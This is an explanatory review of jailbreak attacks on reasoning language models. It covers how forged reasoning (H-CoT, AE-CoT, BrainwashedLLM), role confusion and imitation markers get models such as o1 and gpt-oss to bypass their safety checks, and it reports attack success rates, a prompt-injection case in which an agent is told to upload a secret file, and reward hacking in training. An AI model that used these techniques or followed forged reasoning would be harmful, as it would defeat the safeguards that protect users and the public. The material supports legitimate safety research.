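# Jailbreak attacks that exploit the extended reasoning of language models

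## What are reasoning models and jailbreaks?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before its final answer. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, brought these models to wide attention. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Many reasoning models use the intermediate text to work out whether to refuse a request, and since early 2025 researchers have published jailbreaks that target this text.

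### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that the company released in August 2025.

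To generate text, the model uses all the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs*, a guide for programmers, calls this loop autoregressive generation. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model must generate them in order.

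When a language model generates a token, nothing checks who wrote the earlier text. If someone inserts a sentence into a passage that the model is supposed to have written, that sentence influences the next token just as the model's own output would. Several attacks on reasoning rely on this.

### How a model learns to reason

Intermediate text helps a model because later tokens can build on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then justified that answer line by line. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before choosing the coffee bean.

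Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the process as

T, A = M(x, C)

where the model M takes a prompt x and its context C and returns intermediate reasoning T and an answer A. T is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. Earlier chat models would also produce one if a user asked them to work step by step, whereas a reasoning model does it unasked. The survey finds no obvious structural difference between the two kinds of model, since developers build reasoning models on top of well-trained chat models. What differs is the training.

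Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text and then refine it in a stage called post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its recipe for teaching reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It relied on reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, an early version named R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs. A simple program then gave each output one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for putting the reasoning inside the designated markers. The training signal for output *i* was its advantage over the rest of its group:

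A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for that output, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the format reward), each correct output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the model toward the correct ones.

Nobody graded the reasoning itself, but the model's outputs grew longer during training, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model started going back over its own steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

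None of those rewards concerned harm. DeepSeek later added a reward model (a second model that scores outputs) for safety when training the finished R1. It trained this reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and used it to score the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek used general, preference-based rewards like this one only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them more could lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score should measure. R1's safety training therefore came late, after its habit of problem-solving was well established.

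### How a conversation is divided

The model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Special markers called control tokens separate the user's text, the reasoning and the answer. In gpt-oss, markers show where each message begins and ends and which party it came from, and "channels" separate the reasoning trace from the answer and from calls to outside tools. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to give priority to the system message when instructions conflict, then to the developer who builds a product on the model, and then to the user. A setting for reasoning effort (low, medium or high) changes how long the trace tends to be.

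The provider decides whether users see the trace. OpenAI hid the raw traces of o1 and showed a summary written by a model. It explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it hoped to monitor the traces for signs of behavior such as manipulating the user, and that this would work only if it did not train the traces to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users the unpolished text that might result. It also cited competitive advantage. Anyone who runs the gpt-oss models can see the full trace.

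### Refusal, and reasoning about a policy

In ordinary refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful prompts paired with suitable refusals, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between responses supply the reward. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributed jailbreaks and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) to models having to infer the rule from many labeled examples and having to respond at once.

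Deliberative alignment, the method that OpenAI proposed instead, teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety policy:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. They give it prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and collect traces and answers that refer to the policy. A reward model with access to the policy filters out the poor ones.
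3. They delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without having them in front of it.
4. They apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the results.

OpenAI published a sample trace from o1 to show the effect. The user had encoded a request for help evading the police and added instructions meant to keep the decoded text hidden. o1 decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it, reviewed the policy and refused. A safety check is the part of a trace in which a model judges whether a request is allowed.

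Step 3 fine-tunes the model on traces full of policy, which is somewhat at odds with what the company had written three months earlier about keeping policy training away from the trace. The method spread. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a line of work in which a stronger model writes the policy reasoning and a weaker one learns from it.

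Even a good safety check is text that the model generates. It influences the answer because it comes earlier in the sequence, and it depends on everything before it, including what the attacker wrote.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and how to count them

In its system card for o1, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) defined jailbreaks as "adversarial prompts that purposely try to circumvent model refusals". The attacker is normally the user, and the target is the model's safety training.

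Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, in which a model treats untrusted text as instructions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, and the page contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. The user has asked for nothing harmful and is the victim. Forwarding an email can also be a legitimate task, so refusal training is of limited help.

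Researchers differ on whether prompt injection counts as jailbreaking. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate kinds of attack, while *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists prompt injection as one strategy for jailbreaking. This difference affects how statistics should be read. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that success rates for prompt injection had been falling, but that trend does not necessarily apply to jailbreaks.

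Both are usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a judge decides that the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Suppose a researcher tries 50 harmful requests four times each, and the judge counts 30 of the 200 responses as harmful. The ASR per attempt is 15%. If those 30 responses come from 20 different requests, the ASR per request is 40%. A stricter judge would lower both rates.

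Researchers use published sets of harmful requests, often HarmBench and AdvBench, so that their results can be compared. Peng and colleagues describe HarmBench as a test of a broad range of harmful behaviors, but they caution that safety benchmarks in general are often limited in scope, variety, and similarity to real use.

### What the attacker can reach

Attackers also differ in how much of the token sequence they control. Someone typing into a chat window controls only the user's message. The provider's software adds the control tokens, the model writes the trace and the answer, and the provider can filter the input and output. Anyone with an account can use an attack that works under these conditions, so these attacks matter most for a public service.

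Some programming interfaces, through which other software sends text to a model, also accept a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue. Developers use prefills for harmless purposes, such as making an answer begin in a particular format. An attacker can use one to supply the opening of a compliant answer or, where the interface allows it, of a compliant trace. The model then continues from that opening because each new token depends on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it.

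Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer's supervision. An attacker therefore has full control and can retrain the model, change its internal activations as it runs, or write any tokens, including control tokens, anywhere in the sequence. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals and that it would have no way to revoke access. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model for misuse in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and concluded that the result still fell short of its own threshold for "High" capability in those areas.

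A jailbreak that needs open weights is weaker evidence of practical danger than one that needs only a prompt, because an attacker with the weights could instead train the refusals away. Such jailbreaks are still worth studying, partly because they can also work on other models. Peng and colleagues describe an attack that uses a model's gradients to find strings of characters that suppress refusal. The strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights the attackers did not have.

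### From old jailbreaks to attacks on reasoning

Jailbreaks for earlier chat models mostly relied on how the request was worded. Attackers asked the model to play a character, swapped sensitive words for harmless ones, or appended strings that an optimization program had found. Many of these jailbreaks worked poorly against the first reasoning models. StrongREJECT is an academic test that scores a model's safety against the most effective tenth of a set of known jailbreaks. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its chat model GPT-4o scored 0.220 on this test and o1-preview scored 0.840. On jailbreaks collected from human testers, the scores were 0.770 and 0.960. That December, OpenAI reported that the o1 models also did significantly better than GPT-4o across four jailbreak tests, one of which used jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic.

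The developer tested its own models, using only jailbreaks that were already known. The results are good evidence that o1 resisted the old methods, but they could not show how it would fare against an attack designed for reasoning models. Some of the old methods still worked, however. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite work in which a small change in the grammar of a request was enough to get past o1.

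In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, which let outside researchers read and edit the full traces of a strong reasoning model. New attacks followed within weeks. By April, a survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues had a separate heading for "reasoning exploitation", which included H-CoT and Mousetrap. H-CoT inserts forged reasoning into the prompt and cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% on models including o1, o3 and R1. Mousetrap leads the model through a chain of transformations and succeeded in up to 98% of cases on models including o1-mini. A third attack, RACE, recasts harmful requests as harmless-looking reasoning tasks spread over several turns and had success rates of up to 96%.

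## Why does extended reasoning create new openings?

A reasoning model answers in two stages, and the second depends on the first. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, write this as a product of two probabilities:

p(reasoning, answer | request) = p(reasoning | request) × p(answer | request, reasoning)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the probability that the model writes a particular trace after reading the request. The second is the probability that it then gives a particular answer, based on both the request and the trace. The request's wording can therefore still trigger a refusal after the trace is written. But anyone who influences the trace also influences the answer, even if the request stays the same.

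Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of a model's reasoning traces for a harmful request conclude that it should refuse, and 5% conclude that it may help. The model gives a harmful answer after 1% of the refusing traces and 90% of the permissive ones, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 5.5%. If those two rates stay the same, an attacker who makes half of the traces permissive raises the overall rate to 45.5%, and one who can supply a permissive trace outright raises it to 90%.

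### Where the model settles on a refusal

The formula allows the trace to affect the answer but does not prove that it does. Whether a model refuses or complies could be fixed before it starts reasoning, and the trace would then make no difference. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested this on four open-weight models with 2,446 harmful and borderline requests, sampling up to five traces per request and five answers per trace. A judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The study compared the standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a request with the standard deviation among answers that shared a trace.

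| Model | Average score | Spread for the same request | Spread for the same request and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in gpt-oss-20b. A model starts from the same internal state each time it reads the same request, so if different traces lead to different outcomes, something in the traces must cause the difference. The average scores are not attack success rates, because many of the requests were borderline.

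Many requests showed no spread, and for those the results don't show whether the model decided early or its trace always reached the same verdict. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found early decisions in tool use. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activations whether it would call an outside tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the other choice changed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the trace often rationalized the new choice. Calling a tool is not the same as refusing, but the result suggests that the trace matters most when the request leaves the outcome open.

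Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at 32 such requests for each of two models. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often fixed the outcome. For one request about fraud, an opening that treated the task as the model's own problem led to an average score of 0.98 over 15 completions, while an opening that described someone else asking the question led to 0.00. With the same two openings, the average scores were 1.00 and 0.13 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same teacher model.

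In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome emerged more gradually. The difference may come from the training, since a small model that imitates a larger one's traces could learn to produce text that looks like deliberation but serves little of the same function. But gpt-oss-20b is also the larger model, and the study cannot separate the effect of training from that of size.

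The most direct test of the second term is to replace only the reasoning trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, started with 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused every time. They altered the model's activations to make it write compliant traces, then removed the alteration and substituted those traces for the originals. Compliance rose from 0% to 48%. That is a large effect for text alone, but it comes from one small model, which still refused in about half of the cases.

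A model's tendency to refuse can also drop at the end of its reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate how likely a model was to refuse, based on its activations at each token. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high through most of the trace and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where fixed markers close the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the text), and disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

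This seems to conflict with the finding that the first sentence can decide whether the model complies, especially since both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. One possible explanation is that the classifier partly detects harmful subject matter. Its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary chat, so it could have learned to distinguish refusal from compliance or harmful topics from ordinary ones. A model may represent a topic as harmful throughout a trace that was heading for compliance from the start.

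### Role confusion

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote into the trace or changed the model's activations, but an ordinary chat user can do neither. The control tokens mark any forged reasoning in a chat message as the user's text, so it should have no more influence than any other unverified claim from a user.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models often misidentify who wrote a passage because they infer the author from how it sounds. They call this error role confusion. A model has good reason to trust its own earlier reasoning, since reasoning would be useless if the model had to work out every conclusion again. It gives the same trust to text it mistakes for its own reasoning.

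To measure this, they took neutral passages from the web and wrapped copies of each in the markers for five roles: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool output. They then trained a classifier, which they call a role probe, to predict each copy's role from the model's activations. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

The researchers applied the probe to a harmless conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. The style of the passage had the same internal effect as the marker, and outweighed it when the two conflicted.

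They also built an attack that exploits this weakness. A second language model wrote forged reasoning in the target's style, and the researchers added it to each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They sent each request only once. Without the forgery, the six OpenAI models they tested complied with 0% to 4% of requests. With it, attack success exceeded 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% across three sizes of GPT-5.

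Two variations help to explain why it worked:

- **Absurd arguments.** Some forgeries justified compliance with an irrelevant fact, such as the color of the user's clothes. They succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible arguments. The attack evidently did not depend on persuasion.
- **A change of style.** Another model rephrased the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target's verbal habits. Success fell from 61% to 10%.

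The probe gave the forgeries an average probability of 79% of being reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rephrased forgeries. Across 626 attempts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 90% in the group with the highest. These attempts include both the original and rephrased forgeries, so the difference partly reflects the effect of changing the style and is not fully independent evidence.

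Later work supports the main idea but not the claim that only style matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) studied text that impersonates the user and found that models rely on both content and structure, in proportions that vary by model. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist either kind of deception gave it little or no resistance to the other.

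*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture for forged reasoning. The researchers hid malicious instructions in a document that an AI agent had to summarize. Against MiniMax-M2.5, instructions written in the model's own reasoning style and enclosed in imitation markers succeeded in 42% of runs on one task and 50% on another. Without the markers, the rates were 8% and 10%. The same instructions in an ordinary user's voice never worked. The attacks were much less successful against GLM-5.2, where the highest rate was 16%.

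It is also uncertain whether attacks succeed because models can't tell instructions from data. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested whether two older models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, internally distinguish the two when formatting cues such as quotation marks are misleading. A classifier applied to their activations scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least in that setting, the models' activations contained the distinction, so a successful attack could mean that the models failed to use it.

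In June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could by then mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to rely less on reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. That would leave the underlying confusion in place and could make the models rely less on their real reasoning too.

### Five kinds of opening

Chen and colleagues sorted earlier attacks into three groups: those that disguise the harmful intent, those that overload the reasoning, and those that skip it. Grouping attacks by what the attacker changes gives a finer division and also shows how much access each attack needs.

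| What the attacker changes | How it helps the attacker | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the reasoning | A permissive argument takes the place of the model's own safety check | A prompt, for forged reasoning; a prefill or open weights, to write in the trace itself |
| The length of the reasoning | Long harmless reasoning may weaken refusal, and needless reasoning wastes the provider's computing power | A prompt or a document that the model retrieves; control of training data or weights, for hidden triggers |
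| The form of the task | The harmful request emerges only as the model solves a puzzle or decodes a message | A prompt |
| The boundary between reasoning and answer | The model treats its reasoning as finished and answers without a safety check | A prompt, for imitation markers; open weights, to place real control tokens freely or search with gradients |
| The information that the trace leaks | The attacker learns how the model judges requests and what its reasoning sounds like | A visible trace, or another source of examples |

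Changing the form of the task affects the first term of the formula by making a trace with a proper safety check less likely. An attacker who writes directly in the trace bypasses the first term and leaves only the second. Forged reasoning in a prompt falls between these two attacks, and how close it comes to a real trace depends on role confusion.

The boundary between reasoning and answer is itself a weakness. In one attack, Chen and colleagues made the prompt look as if the model had already finished reasoning and decided to help, and succeeded on more than 70% of AdvBench requests. In another, which requires the model's weights, they searched for strings of characters that would make the model start its answer at once. The strings they found contained none of the model's markers for this boundary. Filtering markers out of user messages is sensible but insufficient, because the model has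 also learned to start answering in response to other cues.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attacks meant to make a model reason for far too long rather than give a harmful answer. Some plant a trigger during training, while others slow the model down through material it finds in a search.

One attack can use several openings. Ye and colleagues needed samples of each target's reasoning before they could imitate it, and Illendula and colleagues collected their samples by running open-weight models. Both attacks used leaked information to change the content of the reasoning.

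### Room to notice and correct

Reasoning also gives a model a chance to catch an attack, as o1 did with the encoded request in OpenAI's published example. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite early evidence that more reasoning can make a model more robust.

Yang, Meier and colleagues measured some of this protection. When they pushed their model's activations toward compliance but kept its original trace, it complied with 39% of the harmful requests. When they deleted the trace and applied the same kind of push, it complied with 70%, so the original reasoning had been preventing some compliance. But when they let the model write a new trace under the same push, compliance reached 94%, so the protection depended on the trace itself staying sound. The requests were plainly worded, so the experiment does not show how well reasoning exposes disguised ones.

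Reasoning models appear to find it harder to recover from bad reasoning in their own traces than to recognize it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave DeepSeek's distilled R1 models problems in mathematics, science and coding, together with reasoning that belonged to a different problem. The larger models could almost always tell whether the reasoning was relevant. But when the researchers placed the same reasoning at the start of the models' own traces, accuracy fell sharply, in the worst case by 92% of its original level.

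They read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model by hand. In 28, the model kept working on the wrong problem. It re-examined its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check steps within the line of reasoning it was already following. In 30 successes, it identified the mismatch during its reasoning 16 times and returned to the right problem while writing the answer 9 times. The other 5 were lucky guesses.

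More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted harmful questions into the reasoning traces of three model families while the models worked on harmless problems, and the smallest model in each family resisted best. When they put the attack in the user's message instead, the larger R1 models resisted better than the smaller ones.

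## Can forged reasoning in a prompt switch off the safety check?

In January 2025, forged reasoning in the user's message was enough to get past the safety checks of some leading models. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "hijacking the chain of thought", used this method to raise attack success on OpenAI's o1 from 0.8% to 94.6%. The paper, by a team from Duke University and Accenture, also served as a report to OpenAI's early-access safety testing program for o3-mini.

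### A forged verdict and forged work

Kuo and colleagues divide a reasoning trace into two phases. In the justification phase, the model considers whether its policy allows the request, so this phase is the safety check. In the execution phase, it works out the answer. They write the sequence as

x → T_J → T_E → O(x)

where x is the request, T_J the justification, T_E the execution and O(x) the answer. Real traces can switch between the two phases several times, and a trace that decides on refusal often has no execution phase at all.

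The researchers tried forging each phase. They first took o1's stated reservations about a request, reversed them to declare the request permissible, and added the result to the prompt. o1 kept refusing. Forged execution text did not help as long as the prompt also contained the forged permission. The researchers report that o1 refused these variants consistently, but the paper includes no success rate for them.

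They then left out the question of permission and wrote new text that read like the notes of a model already working on the task. To match the style, they collected the reasoning o1 displayed while answering harmless questions on related subjects. With the forged text in the prompt, o1 often skipped its safety check and wrote the harmful answer.

### The tests of January 2025

Kuo and colleagues built a benchmark called Malicious-Educator, with 50 requests in ten categories that include economic crime, terrorism and self-harm. In each request, the user poses as an instructor preparing material for a class, such as one for police officers or criminology students, and asks how criminals operate. The pretext tests an allowance in OpenAI's policy, which lets models give general, neutral information on harmful topics for educational purposes, but the requests go well beyond it. The researchers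 used o1's refusals as a criterion for selecting requests, so its very low rate of compliance before the attack is partly a result of that selection.

They made ten attempts per request on o1 and o3-mini and five on o1-pro. They tested o1 and o1-pro through the ChatGPT website, using five paid accounts in the United States, because that is the version most people use. For o3-mini, they used a December 2024 version through an API. They counted an attempt as a failure if the model refused or gave only harmless material, such as advice on preventing the crime. For comparison, they ran two older jailbreaks: DeepInception, which hides a request inside fiction, and SelfCipher, which frames the conversation as if it were in code.

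| Model | No attack | DeepInception | SelfCipher | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 32.0% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 28.6% | 75.4% | 98.0% |

A language model also rated the harmfulness of every answer from 0 to 5, with failed attempts scoring 0. On o1, the average rating was 0.50 for SelfCipher and 4.30 for H-CoT. Dividing each average by the method's success rate gives a rough average for successful attempts alone, about 1.6 for SelfCipher and 4.5 for H-CoT. SelfCipher's successes were therefore mostly mild, while H-CoT tended to produce the detailed material requested. H-CoT's success rate on o1 was at least 90% in nine of the ten categories and 75% in the tenth, sexual crime.

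These rates measure forged reasoning combined with a teaching pretext. The pretext alone achieved almost nothing (first column), but the experiment does not show how well the forged text would have worked without it.

Under attack, o1 sometimes displayed reasoning in Hebrew, Japanese, Tamil or another language, although every prompt was in English. Kuo and colleagues took this as a sign that the forged text had destabilized the model's safety reasoning. But a change of language does not by itself show that the attack affected the safety check.

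### Other models, dates and locations

The forged text for all three OpenAI models came from o1. Of the three, o3-mini had the highest success rate, even though the tested version did not display its reasoning and an attacker could not have collected samples of it. The paper's discussion describes the o3-mini result as lower than o1's and concludes that each series of models needs its own forged text. The paper's table does not support this, since o3-mini scored higher than o1 on both success rate and harmfulness.

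Kuo and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with five attempts per request. R1 refused about 20% of the time without an attack and 4% with H-CoT. Gemini refused less than 10% of the time without an attack, and H-CoT changed its tone from cautious to eager. Because both models rarely refused even without an attack, these results provide less evidence about forged reasoning than the OpenAI results do. Separately, the safety filter on R1's website replaced harmful answers with a refusal only after they had begun to appear on the screen, so a user could save the original.

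In February 2025 the researchers repeated the benchmark on o1 and found that it had become significantly less safe in several categories. They suspected that OpenAI was trading safety for performance after the release of R1, but their only evidence was the timing. Connecting through proxy servers in other countries also substantially changed how often o1 refused. It is hard to tell whether these differences came from the model or from the service around it. ChatGPT could take most of a day to register a change of location, and the team noticed slightly different levels of safety checking for different kinds of paid account. H-CoT's success rate stayed high across these dates and locations.

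### Why forged work might succeed

Kuo and colleagues explain the contrast between the two kinds of forgery with information theory. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain an outcome is. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. In the execution phase, they suggest, the model narrows down a vast range of possible solutions, which amounts to minimizing

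H(T_E | x)

In the justification phase it matches its reasoning against a fixed safety policy, which amounts to maximizing

I([x, T_J]; policy)

On this account, a forged permission lowers the mutual information below the level the request alone would give, and the model compensates by writing a new justification for refusing. Forged execution text contains no verdict to compare with the policy, so the model would have to check a whole line of work, which is harder.

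The researchers call this an analogy and not a formal proof, and the mathematics does fail if one takes it literally. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I([x, T_J]; policy) = I(x; policy) + I(T_J; policy | x)

The last term cannot be negative, so adding a forged justification can never lower the total. If the policy is fixed, there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, so every term is zero. The team also didn't measure either quantity in a model. This leaves only the informal idea that a model can easily check a claim about its own policy, and is less likely to check a page of work that makes no such claim.

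Later evidence limits even that version by showing that a forged permission can work on some models. The forgeries that Ye and colleagues wrote for six newer OpenAI models were justifications, and most of them succeeded as long as they kept the target's style. They also hid forged reasoning in a web page that an AI agent had to summarize. A planted command to upload a secret file worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. Adding forged reasoning that justified the command raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

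Ye and colleagues did not test o1, so the difference may come from the models. It may also come from the style of the forged text. The summaries o1 displayed were written by another model, so a forged permission in that style might not have resembled o1's own reasoning. But the forged execution text imitated the same summaries and succeeded, which suggests that role confusion was not the only factor.

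### Models with no trace to hijack

If H-CoT works by making a model skip its safety check, it should have no effect on a model that answers directly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, ran the attack on eight OpenAI models, three of which do no extended reasoning. They used Kuo and colleagues' 50 requests. Six language models voted on whether each attack had worked, and people reviewed the unclear cases.

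| Model and version | Extended reasoning | SelfCipher | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | No | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 52% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No | 10% | 96% |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | Yes | 6% | 96% |
| o1 (December 2024) | Yes | 0% | 70% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Yes | 0% | 80% |
| o3 (April 2025) | Yes | 0% | 16% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | Yes | 0% | 40% |

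H-CoT evidently also works on non-reasoning models. GPT-4.1 is the clearest example, because it refused all 50 requests when there was no attack, and the two older jailbreaks succeeded on only 8% and 10% of them.

GPT-4.1 does not have this phase, so the forged text cannot have made the model skip it. The text may have worked simply as context, by making the prompt look like a task in progress. A model trained to continue text and follow instructions tends to carry on with such a task. That explanation would also apply to o1, and it would make H-CoT less of an attack on reasoning than its name implies. However, the same text could succeed for different reasons on different models.

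Reasoning did not reliably protect the models either, since o1-mini was as vulnerable as GPT-4.1. The two newest reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, resisted best. OpenAI released both after H-CoT had appeared, and the forged text imitated o1, so their resistance could reflect better safety reasoning, specific training against the attack, or a poorer match between the forged text and their own style. When Zhang and colleagues added instructions that carry more authority than the user's, the attack's success rate rose from 16% to as much as 38% on o3, and from 40% to 56% on o4-mini. Their 70% rate on o1 is lower than Kuo and colleagues' 94.6%, but the two teams accessed the model in different ways and used different judges.

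### Automated forgeries

H-CoT has a practical drawback, which is that every request needs its own forged text. Two attacks from 2026 automate the writing.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, built AE-CoT, a program that searches for effective forgeries. They ran H-CoT on o1, broke the resulting traces into parts, and had the program combine the parts in new ways. Another language model first rewords the harmful request as a mild question from a teacher. The program then sends a batch of candidate prompts to the target, a judge scores the answers from 0 to 5, and the program builds the next batch from the best candidates, with some random changes.

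On 50 requests from AdvBench, AE-CoT improved on H-CoT most where H-CoT's fixed text was weakest, raising success from 54% to 92% on o1-mini and from 36% to 54% on GPT-5. On o3-mini, R1, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, H-CoT already succeeded on at least 86% of requests, and AE-CoT's search added only 2 to 6 percentage points.

Some of this gain probably comes from repeated attempts, because Li and colleagues count a request as broken if any attempt gets a harmful answer, although elsewhere they describe the rate as a share of responses. In a small test of cost, the program sent the target an average of about 19 prompts per request, at a total cost of about 35 cents. The program also chooses its prompts by a judge's score, which can favor answers that only look harmful to that judge. Li and colleagues checked their results with other judges and with people.

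They conclude that AE-CoT exploits the structure of a model's reasoning, but their own tests leave room for doubt. When they removed the mild rewording, success on o1-mini fell from 90% to 50%, a larger drop than from removing any other component. Replacing the repeated search with a single round cost only 10 points. A good part of the attack's power therefore lies in an ordinary disguise that has nothing to do with reasoning. AE-CoT also worked well on models that answer directly. Prompts that the program had developed against Grok-3 succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o within ten tries, against 84% for H-CoT. (Qwen3-235B appears in the study both as a reasoning model and as a non-reasoning one, so the comparison between the two groups is not entirely clean.)

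Simple defenses did little to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. A limit on answer length, a safety reminder and an additional safety filter each left the attack's success rate at 90%. Combining all three with less random sampling lowered it to 60%, but would probably make the model worse for ordinary users.

*BrainwashedLLM* (Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav, 2026) prepares its attack without consulting the target. AE-CoT needs the target's answers to guide its search, and AutoRAN, another automated attack, uses clues in the target's refusals. BrainwashedLLM instead trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write the forgeries on the attacker's own computer. It uses the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, but rewards reasoning that contains no refusals or safety advice. The model soon learned to avoid penalties by writing almost no reasoning, so the researchers had to reward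 length as well.

They then gave the small model's reasoning to four larger open-weight models and made five attempts per request. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one answer was harmful.

| Target | Plain request | With forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48% | 90% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 22% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24% | 74% |

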